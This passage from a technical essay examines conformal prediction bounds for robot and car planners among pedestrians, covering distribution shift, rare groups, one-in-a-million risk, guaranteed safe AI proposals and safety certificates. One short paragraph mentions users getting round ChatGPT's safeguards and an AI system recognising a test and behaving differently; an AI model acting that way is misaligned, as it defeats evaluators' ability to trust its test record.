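In a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps and a 95% target, the bands contained 498 of 500 test paths. Replanning lowered the average objective value, which penalised speed, from 414 to 367.

A second test used the driving simulator CARLA, where a car spent 30 seconds at an intersection with four pedestrians. No plan for the full 30 seconds satisfied the constraints, so the car planned five seconds ahead and kept replanning. It violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs.

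This result supports the theorem less than it seems to. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for 30 steps although the trip had 60, which doubles the union bound on failure from 5% to 10%. They also used the smallest radius from any forecast origin, and let the planner violate the safety constraint, with a penalty, when it had no other solution. The result is therefore evidence about this modified planner. One violation in 100 independent runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%.

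Later planners often use online methods. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive conformal regions to build "shields" that block unsafe actions. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only long-run coverage, so its guarantee alone does not limit the risk on any particular trip.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar argument for AI systems in general. It has three parts:

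- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof or a bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One ranking of verifiers runs from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

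The pedestrian planner contains a small version of each part. Its forecasts and radii are the world model, the condition $c\ge0$ is the specification, and the constraint check is the verifier. The coverage guarantee links the model to reality because it bounds how often pedestrians do something the model rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and verifying safety for each one. A conformal band is such a set, with a known bound on its error rate.

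They also give a formula for imperfect models. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This requires the error probability at each step to be at most $\epsilon$ given that the model has been right so far. If $\epsilon$ bounds only the unconditional error probability at each step, the bound is $1-n\epsilon$. A joint band doesn't require combining per-step probabilities, because its $1-\alpha$ guarantee covers the whole path.

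A coverage guarantee applies only to forecast errors, and it doesn't help write the specification. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning, control or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions. The pedestrian planner's proof assumes that the robot knows where everyone is now and moves exactly as its model predicts. The CARLA car did not fully meet these assumptions, which is one reason it needed the relaxed constraint. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that support formal verification, and cites methods that can measure how much a model's simplified description differs from the system it represents.

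Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence, partly because conditions shift over long horizons. Their objection also applies to conformal bounds, which come from test data.

### When the plan changes the paths

The pedestrian planner's guarantee assumes that the robot's movements don't affect the pedestrians, but people may step back from a fast car or walk in front of a slow one. A new band changes the robot's plan, which changes how people move, so the calibration paths no longer represent how they move.

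*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) measured this effect in simulations of vehicles that react to each other. With three vehicles and a target miss rate of 10%, calibrating once on 1,000 paths gave a miss rate of 40.4%. Splitting the same number of paths into four rounds and recalibrating after each change of plan lowered the miss rate to 11.0%, or 7.1% when the forecaster was also retrained. Collision rates were 2.3% with one calibration, 1.0% with four and zero with four plus retraining, compared with 35% when the vehicles ignored forecast uncertainty.

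The shift can also make a band too wide. With two vehicles and a target miss rate of 15%, calibrating once gave a miss rate of 0.3%. The vehicle was so cautious that it reached its goal in only 90.5% of runs, compared with about 97% after repeated calibration.

These miss rates are averages over individual positions, so they don't establish joint coverage. The theoretical guarantee also applies only once the cycle of planning and recalibrating settles. Binny and Dixit prove that it settles if each change in the band causes a smaller change in the next one. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the bands began to change again in later rounds.

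Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to protect every round, including the early ones. They assume that changing the plan from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ moves a pedestrian's path by at most $\beta_T$ times the largest change in the robot's controls. If $q$ is the conformal radius under the old plan, a safe radius for the new plan is

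$$r'=q+\beta_T\,\lVert\pi'-\pi\rVert .$$

The new plan depends on the new radius, so they also assume a limit on how much the plan changes when the radius does. Multiplying that limit by $\beta_T$ gives a single constant, $\kappa$. When $q$ is smaller than the current radius $r$, the smallest radius that satisfies the resulting inequality is

$$r'=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a simulation with five other drones, $\kappa$ was 0.6, the starting radius was 8 metres and the first measured radius was 1.31 metres. The formula reduces the radius to 3.82 metres for the next round, rather than straight to 1.31. By the fifth round the radius was about one metre.

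The allowance mattered most in a test with a car and a pedestrian. With it, the radius settled near 0.78 and joint coverage was at the 90% target. With a fixed radius of about 0.54, the band almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without the allowance also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds. The simulated pedestrian typically left the band by moving away from the car, so low coverage did not mean frequent collisions. In the drone test, every method avoided all collisions because the other drones hardly changed their behaviour.

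This approach requires a limit, $\beta_T$, on how strongly people react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow $\beta_T$ to be estimated from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy. This limit also grows with the horizon, at least in proportion to the number of steps if a pedestrian who has been pushed aside stays aside, and exponentially if small displacements get amplified.

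Each round's guarantee also holds with only 95% confidence, so the 5% error probabilities add up to 100% over 20 rounds. A guarantee for all 20 rounds together would require a much higher confidence level in each.

A more general remedy is to calibrate for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. Lindemann and colleagues suggest this for their planner, and *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines robust conformal prediction with generative models. If distance is measured by total variation, a shift of $\epsilon$ raises the miss probability by at most $\epsilon$. A user who wants at most 5% misses under a shift of up to two percentage points can therefore calibrate for a 3% miss rate, but still has to justify the assumption that the shift is no larger than that.

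### Rare and dangerous situations

Even without distribution shift, average coverage can hide failures in rare situations, like the utility's heat waves. If a child runs across the square on 1% of the robot's trips, a band with 95% coverage could miss the child's path every time.

Requiring 95% coverage in each exact situation would be safer, but any method that guarantees this for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous feature (Barber, Candès and colleagues, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, 2019). The calibration data almost never contain the exact value at hand, so they can't rule out completely different outcomes there.

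A weaker requirement is 95% coverage, or a miss rate of at most $\alpha = 0.05$, in every group that makes up at least a fraction $g$ of cases. A band with an overall miss rate of $\alpha g$ meets this requirement, because a group that large with a miss rate above $\alpha$ would by itself push the overall rate above $\alpha g$. For groups of 1%, this means calibrating at 99.95% overall coverage. The bands would be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better.

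In practice, the operator can define the dangerous groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. For trips with a child near the robot's route, a finite 95% band needs only 19 calibration paths. If such trips make up 1% of the total, collecting 19 takes about 1,900 trips, almost as many as the 1,999 paths needed for a 99.95% band. But separate calibration keeps the bands on other trips narrow. The operator could also stage extra trials with children, provided the children behave as they would on a real trip.

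This protects only groups that somebody thought of and that the robot can recognise when it issues the forecast. A trip past a child hidden behind a parked van belongs to the dangerous group, but the robot may treat it as ordinary.

### One in a million

A 5% risk of harm is far too high for most safety-critical uses. For a risk of one in a million, a finite conformal band requires 999,999 calibration paths, and it then uses the largest error among them. Even if the paths are independent, there is a 37% chance that the band's true miss probability exceeds one in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million paths.

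Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. A car that fails on average once every million miles would pass this test 37% of the time, so passing is not enough to conclude that a car's failure rate is probably lower than that.

Redundancy can reduce the amount of data needed. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand trips and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million trips. Each could be calibrated with about a thousand paths. But if fog disables both once in 10,000 trips, they fail together at least 100 times as often as independence would imply. Finding such a common cause by testing would take tens of thousands of joint trials, so the case for independence has to come mainly from engineering.

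Simulation can easily generate a million paths, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator. At this risk level, only a tiny shift between the simulated and real distributions is acceptable. If their total variation distance is one in 100,000, the bound on harm rises from one in a million to eleven in a million.

Calibrating directly on harm also helps, because most misses are harmless. In the three-vehicle test, the miss rate was 40% but the collision rate was 2.3%. Scoring each run by how close it came to a collision could give a tighter bound than scoring it by forecast error, but it wouldn't remove the need for a million runs.

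### Repeated use

Risk also accumulates over many trips. If each trip has a 0.1% risk of harm and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 trips is 63%. Without independence, the upper bound on that chance is the number of trips times $\alpha$, which reaches 100% for 1,000 trips.

An operator can fix a total risk in advance and divide it equally among the trips. To keep the total within 5% over 1,000 trips, each trip can have a risk of at most 0.005%, which requires 19,999 calibration paths. In general, a 5% total requires about 20 calibration paths for every trip to be certified. A large fleet might collect that many, but it would also have more trips to certify.

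A long-run guarantee can't replace a fixed limit on total risk, because widening the prediction sets after a miss doesn't undo a collision. When the sets become infinite, no route is safe for every path in them, so the robot also needs a safe way to stop. Fang proved that no method can keep the risk of every bounded set low if the process may change without limit.

### Adversaries and new events

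Someone who wants to block the robot could learn how wide its bands are and step just outside them. The probability $\alpha$ doesn't apply to such a person, because it describes people who behave like those in the calibration data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also suggest that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make the test runs unrepresentative.

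Gradual changes can have the same effect. Human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and a safety record from the first year would then be a poor predictor of safety in the fifth.

For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and, if they don't, trigger a backup system with its own, smaller safety specification. The monitor could react to rain, an unusual crowd or a faulty sensor before anything goes wrong. It could also run a time-uniform test on the miss rate, but that usually needs many trips to detect a problem, and the first event of a new kind may already cause harm. The backup's safety can't rest on the same coverage guarantee, because the backup has to work in conditions that nobody calibrated for.

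### Reachable sets from a known model

A reachable set contains every position that an agent could reach under a known model and stated limits. For example, a pedestrian who moves at no more than 2 metres per second must be within 10 metres of the starting point after five seconds. Computing the set requires no calibration paths, and if the limit is correct, the set is valid even for adversarial agents, in rare situations and over any number of trips.

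The drawback of a reachable set is its size. In the car–pedestrian simulation, the pedestrian's reaction to the car adds a speed of at most 1 to the forecast. If we ignore a little random noise, the reachable set after five seconds has a radius of 5 around the forecast, compared with a conformal radius of 0.78. A robot that had to avoid such a large circle around everyone would often have no route.

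The set is also only as reliable as its model. A person running at 5 metres per second breaks the 2-metre limit, and the calculation gives no probability for that. If the model was learned from data, we need to measure how often reality departs from it, and conformal prediction can do that. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to combine conformal prediction with formal verification.

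A robot could also use both kinds of set, conformal bands to plan its ordinary route and reachable sets to keep an emergency stop safe. If stopping takes one second, a pedestrian limited to 2 metres per second can move only 2 metres in that time, which leaves the robot much more room.

### What the certificate should state

A safety certificate needs to state the conditions under which its bound holds. It should also state a confidence level for the calibration set used, which Lützow and colleagues consider necessary for safety-critical applications.

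In the table's example, the delivery robot's operator has recorded 598 independent crossings and sets the threshold at the largest score. This limits the miss probability to 0.5% with 95% confidence, and the operator adds another 0.5 percentage points for possible shift.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The cases that the calibration data represent, including the planner in use | Crossings of one square in dry daylight, with at most four pedestrians and the current planner |
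| Kind of coverage | Single steps or whole paths, any groups with separate guarantees, and the confidence in this calibration set | All pedestrians and all steps together, with 95% confidence; no separate guarantee for children |
| Miscoverage level $\alpha$ | The risk per use and in total | 1% per crossing and 10% in total |
| Lead time | The longest period covered, and when it starts | Five seconds from the start of the crossing, fixed before calibration |
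| Permitted shift | How far conditions may depart from the calibration data, and in what measure | 0.5 percentage points in total variation, already included in the 1% |
| Expiry | The number of uses, and the events that end the guarantee early | Ten crossings, or sooner if the planner changes or a monitor detects conditions outside the population |

With these numbers, 598 recorded crossings are enough to certify only ten new ones, and few cities would accept the total risk. The certificate might support a short trial with a person ready to stop the robot, but not routine deliveries.
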